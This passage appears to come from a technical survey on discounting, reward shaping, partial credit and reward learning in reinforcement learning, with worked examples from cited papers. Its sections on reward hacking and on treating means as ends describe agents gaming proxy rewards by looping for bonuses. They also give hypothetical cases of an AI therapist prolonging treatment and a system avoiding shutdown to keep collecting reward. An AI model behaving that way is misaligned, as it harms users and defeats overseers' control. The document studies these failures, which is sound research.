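bias ≤ (D/2) × κ(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − D/2))).

With the factors above, a maximum reward of 1, and κ and D at their largest possible values of 10 and 2, this again gives 90. If the states differ in value by at most 1, it gives at most 9. If actions do not affect the next state, the bias is zero, and the agent can safely maximise its immediate reward.

Jiang and colleagues also found that a short horizon helped in a task too large to solve exactly, where the agent searched ahead by simulating random futures from its current state. The agent always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

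A designer can't use the bound to choose γ, because evaluating the loss requires the true environment. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means computing a policy from part of the data for each candidate factor, then scoring that policy with γₑ on an environment estimated from the rest. In their random tasks, this came close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data. They caution that small validation sets give biased scores, which can favour short-sighted policies.

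### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is a standard protection against overfitting that penalises extreme estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a lower discount factor is equivalent to a particular penalty. Their proof takes δ, the correction to a value estimate in temporal-difference learning, and rewrites it with the task's own factor:

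r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γₑ) × [(γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s)].

The first three terms in the brackets are an ordinary correction at γₑ with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate V(s) toward zero. It is exactly what the algorithm would get from an added penalty of λV(s)², with

λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ).

The factor in front of the brackets only reduces the learning rate. Take γₑ = 0.99, γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and estimates of V(s) = 4 and V(s′) = 5. The left side is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. On the right, the brackets contain 1.1 + 4.95 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.65, and multiplying this by 0.9/0.99 also gives 1.5. The two algorithms therefore produce the same estimates at every step.

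The penalty applies to a state each time it appears in the data, so it has little effect on rarely visited states, where estimates are least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore expected heavy discounting to help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and they confirmed this in random tasks with few states. In the same tasks, heavy discounting helped more when the data were scarce or the agent moved slowly between different parts of the environment. A conventional penalty on the estimates worked about as well as heavy discounting in these tasks.

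Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that learns a policy and value estimates together, and scored them on undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps of experience, discount factors around 0.99 did best. With less experience, lower factors were generally better, such as 0.8 for Ant, a four-legged robot. Results varied widely between robots, and the researchers recommend searching for the best factor separately for each task and amount of data.

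With a fixed γ, this penalty remains even with unlimited data, because the agent still learns the values of the more heavily discounted task. Designers can raise γ during training to avoid this, as OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agents. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, extend the idea to agents that face a series of similar tasks. Data from earlier tasks make the agent's estimates more accurate in the next one, so it can plan further ahead with the same amount of new data.

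### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Most real agents observe only part of their environment. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) argues that short horizons do less harm to such agents. An agent that can't distinguish two situations has to treat them alike, so it has fewer opportunities to use a long-term plan.

They generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observable groups. As they merged more states, the preferred policy tended to stop changing at a lower discount factor. With a single group, a discount factor of zero was enough to find that policy. Even with all ten states visible, using too low a factor lost only a few percent of the optimal value on average.

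They also trained agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to balance a pole on a moving cart. With exact sensor readings, the highest of five discount factors, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise in the readings, lower factors could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

This evidence has limits. Merging states in a random task averages out differences that were already small, but in the maze where the agent needs a key from the third fork, hiding the key from view would not make the third turn less important. Lefebvre and Durand's theory is also less clear-cut than their conclusion, since merging states increased the differences in value in some of their simulations.

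### One unit now or ten units later

Suppose an agent can have 1 unit of reward after one step or 10 units after 50 steps, but not both. The small reward is worth γ at the moment of choice, and the large one is worth 10γ⁵⁰. The agent prefers the large reward if

10γ⁵⁰ > γ, or γ > 0.1^(1/49) ≈ 0.954.

| Discount factor γ | Worth of 1 unit after 1 step | Worth of 10 units after 50 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
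| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 unit |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1 unit |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 10 units |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.05 | 10 units |

With γ = 0.95, even an agent with perfect knowledge of the task gives up nine tenths of the available reward. The threshold discount factor corresponds to an effective horizon of only about 22 steps, so a large enough reward can affect the agent's choices even when it lies well beyond the horizon.

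Above 0.954, raising γ does not change the choice. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold below 1. A policy that is optimal at every factor from the threshold upward is called Blackwell optimal. An agent that knows the task exactly gains nothing from a factor above the threshold, and one that learns from data would only add estimation error.

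The threshold is difficult to find because it depends on which rewards exist and how far away they are. If the agent could also choose 100 units after 500 steps, it would switch to that option at about γ = 0.995. A designer who tried factors of 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would see the agent choose 10 units every time and might wrongly conclude that a longer horizon was unnecessary.

Using a discount factor below a high threshold doesn't necessarily lose much reward, either. If the distant reward were 1.1 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 0.998, but choosing wrongly would lose only 0.1. Lefebvre and Durand note that a handful of states can raise the threshold for an entire task, and they suggest research into giving different states different discount factors.

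### Paying for what lies beyond the horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon but compensate the agent for the rewards it no longer takes into account. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, and picks a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ.

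The agent in effect values the next state using a blend of the two estimates, (1 − λ)h(s′) + λV(s′). With λ = 1 it faces the original task, and with λ = 0 it relies on the heuristic for everything beyond the current step. If h is zero everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary heavy discounting.

In the choice between 1 unit and 10, suppose the task's own discount factor is 0.99 and λ is 0.9. The training factor is then 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and without a heuristic the agent takes 1 unit. If the heuristic is accurate, the agent receives most of the larger reward's value on the first step toward it, so it chooses correctly even with λ = 0.

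The method of Cheng and colleagues is closely related to potential-based shaping. If a designer uses h as the potential and computes the bonus with γ but trains with the lower discount factor λγ, the mismatch leaves an extra reward of (1 − λ)γh(s′), which is exactly the term they add. This mismatch is normally a mistake but is useful here, although the result is only as good as h. To limit the damage from a poor h, they raise λ toward 1 during training, which gradually restores the original task.

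The heuristic does not have to be accurate in absolute terms, because adding a constant to it changes nothing. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states, where the agent must accept a penalty to reach the better rewards on the right. Halving the discount factor makes the agent go left for a small reward. They tried two heuristics, one based on the values of a random policy and the other on those of the short-sighted policy. The random policy earns less than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values rise toward the better rewards, and using them with λ = 0.5 led the agent to the best policy. The short-sighted policy's values did so only when λ was much higher.

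Their analysis also favours pessimistic heuristics. Overestimating a state's value can attract the agent to that state, whereas underestimating it does harm mainly when the best policy would pass through the state.

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on a robot-arm task with a reward of −1 at every step until the arm reached its target, using a heuristic based on the distance to the target. It learned much faster than SAC, a standard algorithm. SAC also struggled when given the same heuristic as a potential-based bonus, which they attribute partly to the long horizon, since potential-based shaping does not shorten it. In four walking and swimming tasks, where they learned the heuristic from earlier training runs, their method was again generally faster. However, the gain was minor for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and the method may have settled on a worse policy for the swimmer.

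Shortening the horizon without a heuristic did not improve on SAC when both started from the same imitation of earlier policies. But the heuristic wasn't the only cause of the gains, because performance in Hopper, the one-legged robot, fell when λ rose above 0.98. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC for each task and then also tuned the schedule for λ.

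### Rewards that need little lookahead

A designer can also keep the discount factor and choose rewards that make a long horizon less necessary. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) start from a policy they want the agent to learn. For any reward that makes this policy optimal, they define the "subjective discount" as the lowest value for which the policy is optimal at every discount factor from that value up to the task's own. In a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, they tested 5,000 random rewards that all had the same optimal policy. Agents tended to learn that policy faster from rewards with a low subjective discount.

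They then used linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to find rewards automatically. The program searches for rewards that make the right action beat every alternative by as much as possible, both at the task's own discount factor and at a chosen lower one. In the grid, these rewards led to 88,364 correct actions in 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the original rewards.

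Sowerby and colleagues tested how partial credit interacts with the horizon on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave +1. They placed subgoals at every third state. When every subgoal gave the same slightly better reward, −0.7, the agent still needed a discount factor of about 0.95 and learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards increased toward the goal, the factor it needed (the subjective discount) fell to 0.82 and it learned faster. Carefully chosen rewards for every state lowered the subjective discount to 0.21, but another set of rewards for every state, which left almost no difference in value between good and bad actions, did much worse.

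The linear program needs the target policy as an input, so a designer can't use it to find out what the agent should do. It is more useful for explaining why some partial-credit schemes work better than others, or for teaching behaviour that the designer already knows.

### What common policy-gradient code optimises

So far, the discount factor has defined a clear objective, even if it was the wrong one. In many widely used programs it doesn't. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters to make actions with good consequences more likely. They measure those consequences by the advantage A(s,a), the expected return after an action minus the value of the state. To increase the discounted return, the correct direction is the expected value of

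Σ γᵗ × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) × A(sₜ,aₜ),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ denotes the slope with respect to the parameters. Discounting enters twice: the advantage discounts the rewards that follow each action, and the factor γᵗ reduces the weight of decisions made late in the episode.

Most code omits γᵗ, the factor that discounts the weight of a decision at step t. With γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have a weight of 0.007, so a robot would learn almost nothing about how to act that late in an episode. Sampling states in proportion to their discounted weight instead is wasteful. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) describes drawing a random episode length, running the agent for that long and using only the last state. At γ = 0.99, that takes about 100 steps per sample. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) lists PPO,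 TD3 and SAC among the methods that omit γᵗ, and gives stability and lower variance as the reasons.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened formula is not, in general, the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes two correct choices in a row, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, each controlled by its own parameter. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, so its gradient has a factor of γ for both choices. The undiscounted return is p₁p₂, so its gradient has no factor of γ for either choice. The shortened formula has a factor of γ for the first choice but not the second, and no function has a gradient of that form.

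The common update can move toward the policy that is worst under both objectives. In another of their examples, γ is zero and one parameter controls the choice between actions A and B in every state. A's immediate reward is 2 higher in the first state, and B's is 4 higher in the second. Always choosing A gives a total of 99, and always choosing B gives −99. With γ = 0, the discounted return counts only the first reward, so both objectives favour A. But the common update adds the two immediate differences with equal weight, so it moves toward B.

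A discount factor of zero is an extreme case. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proves that the gap between the common update and the slope of the undiscounted return is at most proportional to 1 − γ. The derivation writes the undiscounted return as a weighted sum of discounted values:

J = Σ d(s)V(s),

where d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. The common update accounts for how a change in the policy affects V, but not for how it affects d. As γ approaches 1, the later visits lose their weight and the omission matters less.

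It also matters whether states share parameters. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that the common update still reaches the best discounted return when each state has its own parameters. In that case, leaving out γᵗ changes how fast the agent learns in each state but not the direction of the update. In the example with A and B, several states shared one parameter, as happens in a neural network. For policies with shared parameters, the paper proves only an approximate result, whose error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

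*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) gives two interpretations of code that omits γᵗ. If the designer cares about undiscounted reward, γᵗ is 1 and leaving it out is correct. The discount in the advantage then makes values easier to learn but adds some bias. If the designer cares about discounted reward, the extra weight on late decisions acts like an additional training task that may help the network learn. Published descriptions often don't make clear which interpretation applies. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms and found that only one acknowledged the omission.

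Leaving γᵗ out of the update doesn't make an agent less short-sighted. Suppose the agent chooses at t = 0, where γᵗ is 1, between 1 unit of reward after one step and 10 units after 50. With γ = 0.9, the small reward has the higher advantage, so the update trains the agent to take it with or without γᵗ.

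## Theory of partial credit: when rewarding a means replaces the end

Suppose an agent stands at a checkpoint. It can finish the task in two steps for a reward of 10, or walk a two-step loop back to the checkpoint, which gives a bonus of 1 on every return. Finishing is worth 10γ², and circling forever is worth γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Circling forever | Bonus above which circling wins |
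|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 49 | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 499 | 0.02 |

Circling becomes better than finishing when γ rises above √0.9, or about 0.949. Heavy discounting can therefore hide a flaw in partial credit. A designer who trains with γ = 0.9 will see the agent finish every time and may conclude that the bonus is harmless. If the designer then raises γ past this threshold so that the agent can plan further ahead, circling becomes optimal.

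Replacing discounting with a time limit doesn't stop the agent from circling. With a limit of 100 steps and γ = 1, the best plan is to circle 49 times and finish in the last two steps, for a total reward of 59. An experimenter who checked only whether the agent finished would count this as a success.

A potential-based bonus would remove the incentive to circle, and so would giving the bonus only once per episode. Either way, the designer first has to notice that the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly. That is harder when a program inferred the reward from human judgments and nobody wrote it down.

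### Conflating reward with value

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a general form of this mistake. It distinguishes terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which a person wants because they lead to something else. When someone picks vegetables over ice cream, an assistant should serve more vegetables if the person enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if the person chose them only to be healthy.

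In reinforcement learning, the reward should describe terminal goals, whereas a state just before the goal has a high value even if being there is unpleasant. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the optimal value V if, for some positive c and some constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV, with 0 < β ≤ 1.

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy counts the full value of each state as reward. The constants c and k are there because rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends.

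Their example has three states, and the designer cares about the average reward per step over an unlimited time, without discounting.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

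Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step at each goal. A lap takes 102 steps and earns 19. This gives an average of 0.186 per step, the best possible. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues call a policy with this average severely misaligned.

Suppose the designer gives partial credit by changing the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 1, a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal. The agent stays at the instrumental goal because staying earns 1 per step, while a full lap earns 21 in 102 steps, or 0.206 per step.

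Conflation has the same effect. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. These values are close because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from a reward of 20. The next table shows the rewards the proxy gives at different degrees of conflation, with c = 1 and the common state fixed at zero.

| β | Proxy reward at instrumental goal | Proxy reward at terminal goal | Proxy average, always moving | Proxy average, staying at instrumental goal | True average of the policy the proxy favours |
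|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.196 | −0.02 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.205 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.377 | 18.63 | −1 |

The switch happens at β ≈ 0.061, with no gradual decline beforehand. A proxy with 94% of its weight on the true reward can therefore lead to the worst possible outcome.

The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, the policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. In this environment the tipping point is close to ε + 1/M, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, conflation of about 0.2% is enough. The proof, in the 2025 extended version, assumes ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which is stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1 it requires M > 900, although the table shows that M = 20 is enough when ε = 0.01.

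Marklund and colleagues also explain the theorem geometrically, using a triangle in which each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. Every policy is a point in the triangle, placed according to the share of time it spends in each state. The points that policies can reach form a smaller triangle, whose corners are staying in the common state forever, staying at the instrumental goal forever, and always moving. A policy that always moves spends only 1 step in 102 at the terminal goal, so the smaller triangle is almost flat.

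A reward function is an arrow in this picture, and the best policy is the corner farthest in the arrow's direction. When M is large, the true reward points almost straight up, toward the terminal goal. Because the triangle is so flat, a slight tilt toward the instrumental goal is enough to make a different corner the farthest.

Heavier discounting also hides this flaw. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent at the instrumental goal gets a discounted proxy return of 20.3 from always moving and 9.6 from staying, so it moves on. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 40.5 from always moving and 96.3 from staying, so it stays.

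The problem comes from giving V as a reward. If the designer used V as a potential instead, an agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would get a bonus of V − V = 0 per step and still incur the penalty of 1.

### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make the example sensitive. The agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can easily revisit other states whose value is high but whose reward is well below average. They expect conflation to be dangerous in other environments with these properties. They support this with an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

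One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer periods. A reward learned from professional transcripts would probably give credit for the short periods. A cured patient stops coming and generates no further reward, so the system could maximise its reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

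In another case, a user wants a system to shut down. A proxy that conflates the means with the end rewards steps toward shutting down as well as the shutdown itself, and the system can keep collecting the reward for those steps only by staying on.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

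### How human choices produce the same mistake

A common way to learn a reward, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. A program then looks for a reward function that explains the choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing clip A over clip B is

σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B),

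where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

People may also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the clip's last state to the sum of its rewards. Suppose both clips start in the common state, and after one step the agent in clip A is still there while the agent in clip B has reached the instrumental goal. A person who understands the task will almost certainly choose B because its final state is worth 18.63 more. The program counts only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns the instrumental goal a higher reward than the common state, when the goal's reward is actually lower by 1.

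Their second theorem shows that the program conflates reward with value completely, learning a reward equal to V plus a constant, if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the program has unlimited data. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to severe misalignment for any M above about 1.01, so the terminal goal does not need to be especially valuable. With longer clips, which the theorem does not cover, the program learns some mixture of reward and value, and they expect this to cause the same problem.

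The failure happens even though the model assumes that people judge the future correctly. People's expectations are useful information, but the agent adds them up as if each were a separate reward.

An agent that doesn't add up future rewards, such as TAMER, avoids the problem. At γ = 0, an agent trained on the learned reward compares 18.63 for staying at the instrumental goal with 19.81 for moving on, and moves on. But the discount factor has to be very close to zero. At γ = 0.1, staying forever is already worth 18.63/0.9 = 20.7, and the agent stays.

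Changing what the program learns can also help. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others on using the optimal advantage as the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. With this reward, moving on from the instrumental goal earns 0 and staying earns −1.19, so the best policy is unchanged. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

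### When a proxy is hackable

Marklund and colleagues describe one way for a proxy to go wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could go wrong at all. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

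J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy return can never reduce the true return. The definition allows two policies to have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Each reward function lists the value of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen.

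| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One omitted room never outweighs a room that counts |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

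A designer can therefore sometimes simplify a reward safely, but only if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that remains.

These four cases assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Learned policies usually assign probabilities to actions, which makes even the first proxy in the table hackable. For example, one robot cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (0.5 versus 0.4) but has a lower true return (0.5 versus 1.4).

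Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Unless one of those conditions holds, some small change in behaviour raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. The result still holds if the agent only uses policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

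Partial credit is almost always hackable in this sense, because it changes the ranking of some imperfect policies. For example, a model that passes nine out of ten tests on every programming problem gets 0.9 from the pass rate and 0 from the binary reward. A model that solves half the problems and fails every test on the rest gets 0.5 from both, so the two rewards rank the models in opposite orders. Potential-based bonuses are an exception.

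But a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return even if training would never find them. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

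### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

The argument for partial credit starts from the fact that real agents rarely find the best policy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues posed what they called the optimal reward problem in 2009, for animals shaped by evolution. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applied it to artificial agents. The designer has an objective reward, which scores the agent, and may train the agent on a different one. The optimal reward is

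R* = arg max E[U(h) | the agent trains on R],

where h is everything that happens while the agent learns and acts, U(h) is the designer's own score for it, and the maximum runs over the rewards the designer is willing to consider. If the objective reward is one of the candidates, R* does at least as well as the objective reward by definition.

Sorg demonstrated that training an agent on a reward that differs from the designer's score can raise that score. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with a supply of worms and a supply of fish. The designer's score is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg trained agents on many different rewards for eating worms, eating fish and going hungry, and kept the reward whose agents had the highest average designer's score.

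Agents trained on the designer's own reward, plus the best constant, needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before fishing was the better strategy. With the optimal reward, they needed 26,000 steps. In longer lifetimes, the optimal reward penalised eating worms, which the designer valued slightly, because worms distracted the agent from learning to fish. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, in which the agent could learn to fish but would have little time to benefit, the optimal reward penalised eating fish and rewarded eating worms, even though the designer valued fish more.

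In another experiment, the agent searched three corridors for a worm and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Sorg added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same situation. Immediately repeating an action earned nothing, so the agent had to keep moving between places to collect the bonus, and moving around is also a good way to find worms. The agent sometimes needed to plan eight steps ahead to see a worm. The bonus could help when it planned fewer steps than that, but gave no benefit when it planned eight or more.

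According to Sorg, a reward different from the designer's helps by compensating for the agent's limitations, such as planning only a few steps ahead or learning slowly, so an agent without such limitations gains nothing from it. Sorg also found that the best potential-based bonus is sometimes worse than a bonus that changes the optimal policy. Potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policy, but this is of little use if the agent will never find that policy. He counts heavy discounting as another way of giving the agent a goal different from the designer's.

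These results don't contradict those of Marklund or Skalse and their colleagues. A reward that prefers worms to fish is hackable, yet it produced the best agent for a particular lifetime. It was safe because Sorg measured every candidate reward against the true objective. Designers often choose a proxy because the true objective is expensive or slow to measure, and then they can't test every candidate this way.

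The optimal reward is also specific to one agent and one lifetime. An agent trained on the reward that is best for a 25,000-step lifetime would keep eating worms worth 0.04 each, however long it lived. More generally, a bonus that helps a weak agent can mislead a stronger one, just as the checkpoint bonus is harmless at γ = 0.9 but harmful at γ = 0.99.

### Partial credit as a hint

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and first author of the 2017 reward-learning work, has argued for keeping the guidance that partial credit gives without changing the definition of the task. His example is an agent that has to write an email. Almost every string of characters is equally bad nonsense, so the reward gives the agent no direction. He agrees that designers should guide the agent toward good behaviour, but thinks that changing the reward is, at least conceptually, the wrong way to do it.

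Christiano proposes treating the original reward as fixed and any auxiliary reward as a hint to the learning algorithm. The algorithm may mostly optimise the hint early in training, but it should gradually move toward optimising the original reward. Partial credit, shaping, artificially steep discounting and demonstrations of successful behaviour all count as hints. He hopes future algorithms will learn to use these hints by themselves.

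The methods of Behboudian and Cheng and their colleagues, which phase out advice and a shortened horizon during training, already work roughly this way.

Christiano nevertheless thinks that the reward should include some forecasts. No agent can learn by trial and error what its actions lead to forty years later, so he sees no real alternative to including the overseer's expectations about long-term consequences. This deliberately makes value part of the reward. His argument concerns an agent that takes a single action, where there are no later rewards to add up and conflating reward with value does no harm. Using the same reward at every step of a long task would bring back the problem that Marklund and colleagues describe.

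Phasing out a hint also doesn't guarantee that the agent will abandon the behavior it learned from the hint. Suppose the agent at the checkpoint trains with γ = 0.99 and a bonus that shrinks slowly from 1 to 0. Finishing becomes the better choice once the bonus falls below 0.2. If the agent finished a few times early in training, it may have estimated the value of finishing well enough to switch. But if it has only ever circled, it has never received the 10 units for finishing, and when the bonus reaches zero it faces the original sparse reward having learned to walk away from the finish.

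## Experiments in simulated control, robotics and games

### How accurate a potential has to be

In the 1999 paper that proved the shaping theorem, Ng and colleagues also tested potentials of different quality. According to Klassen, they compared three agents on the undiscounted grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and one move in five goes in a random direction. One agent had no shaping, one used the distance-based estimate of each square's value as its potential, and one used half that estimate.

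A step toward the goal raises the full estimate by 1/0.8 = 1.25. Away from the edges, random moves are as likely to bring the agent closer to the goal as to take it farther away, so an attempt to move closer gains 0.8 steps on average, for an average bonus of 1. The values in the table also include the −1 for each step.

| Potential | Average reward for trying to move closer | Average reward for trying to move away |
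|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half the estimate | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Full estimate | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the agent can't tell the two attempts apart until information about the goal has spread back across the grid. The half-size potential gives the wrong value for almost every square but still ranks the squares correctly, so the agent gets a hint in the right direction on every move, at half the strength of the full-size potential.

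For the second grid, with its four numbered flags, the simpler potential was

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. With t held fixed, each flag raises the potential by t/5, as if the flags were evenly spaced. Between flags the potential doesn't change, so the agent has to find each one without help. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate. Klassen concludes from the experiments that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful bonuses in practice. Both grids were easy cases, though, because the designers could calculate roughly how far the agent was from finishing.

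### Human trainers who praise too much

Often the only available feedback comes from a person watching the agent. TAMER, which learns from a trainer's approval, has a discount factor of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone pointed out that other systems trained by people had also discounted steeply, and that nobody had remarked on it. Five of the six projects they list used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas factors below 0.9 are rare when a program supplies the reward. The sixth used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept about 13% of its value.

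Their explanation was that people give more praise than blame. They compared the total praise and blame from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise, and one gave equal amounts. The 45 included all eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Surplus praise makes finishing unattractive. If an agent receives an extra reward of c at every step, an episode of T steps gains

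c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, adding a constant reward of c = 0.5 at every step raises the return by about 8.7 for a route that reaches the goal in 19 steps and by 50 for a route that never reaches it. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, because the agent can collect praise forever by moving in a loop.

They first tested this on the hill-climbing task, using reward models learned from 19 trainers. They held each model fixed, varied only the discount factor, and let an agent learn for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. The agents got the worst possible score under all 19 models with γ = 1, and under 18 of them with γ = 0.99. Yet under every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. At γ = 1, many agents performed well early in training and then got worse as they learned to maximise the reward.

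But the 19 people had originally trained agents with a discount factor of zero, and might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained an agent live, each with one of five discount factors. The task was a 30-square grid with a shortest route of 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment, and the session ended after five successes or 300 steps.

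Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more agents succeeded all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not statistically significant. The trainers adapted to the discount factor. All of them gave more praise than blame at γ = 0, while most gave more blame at 0.99 and above. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, which would have kept an undiscounted agent away from the goal. The groups were small, with only seven people each at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1.

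In the shorter paper, Knox and Stone suspected that a discount factor of zero would usually be best for tasks that end. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they tested what happens when the task never ends by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and treating everything as one continuous task. An extra reward of c per step then adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, so the extra reward no longer favours policies that avoid the goal.

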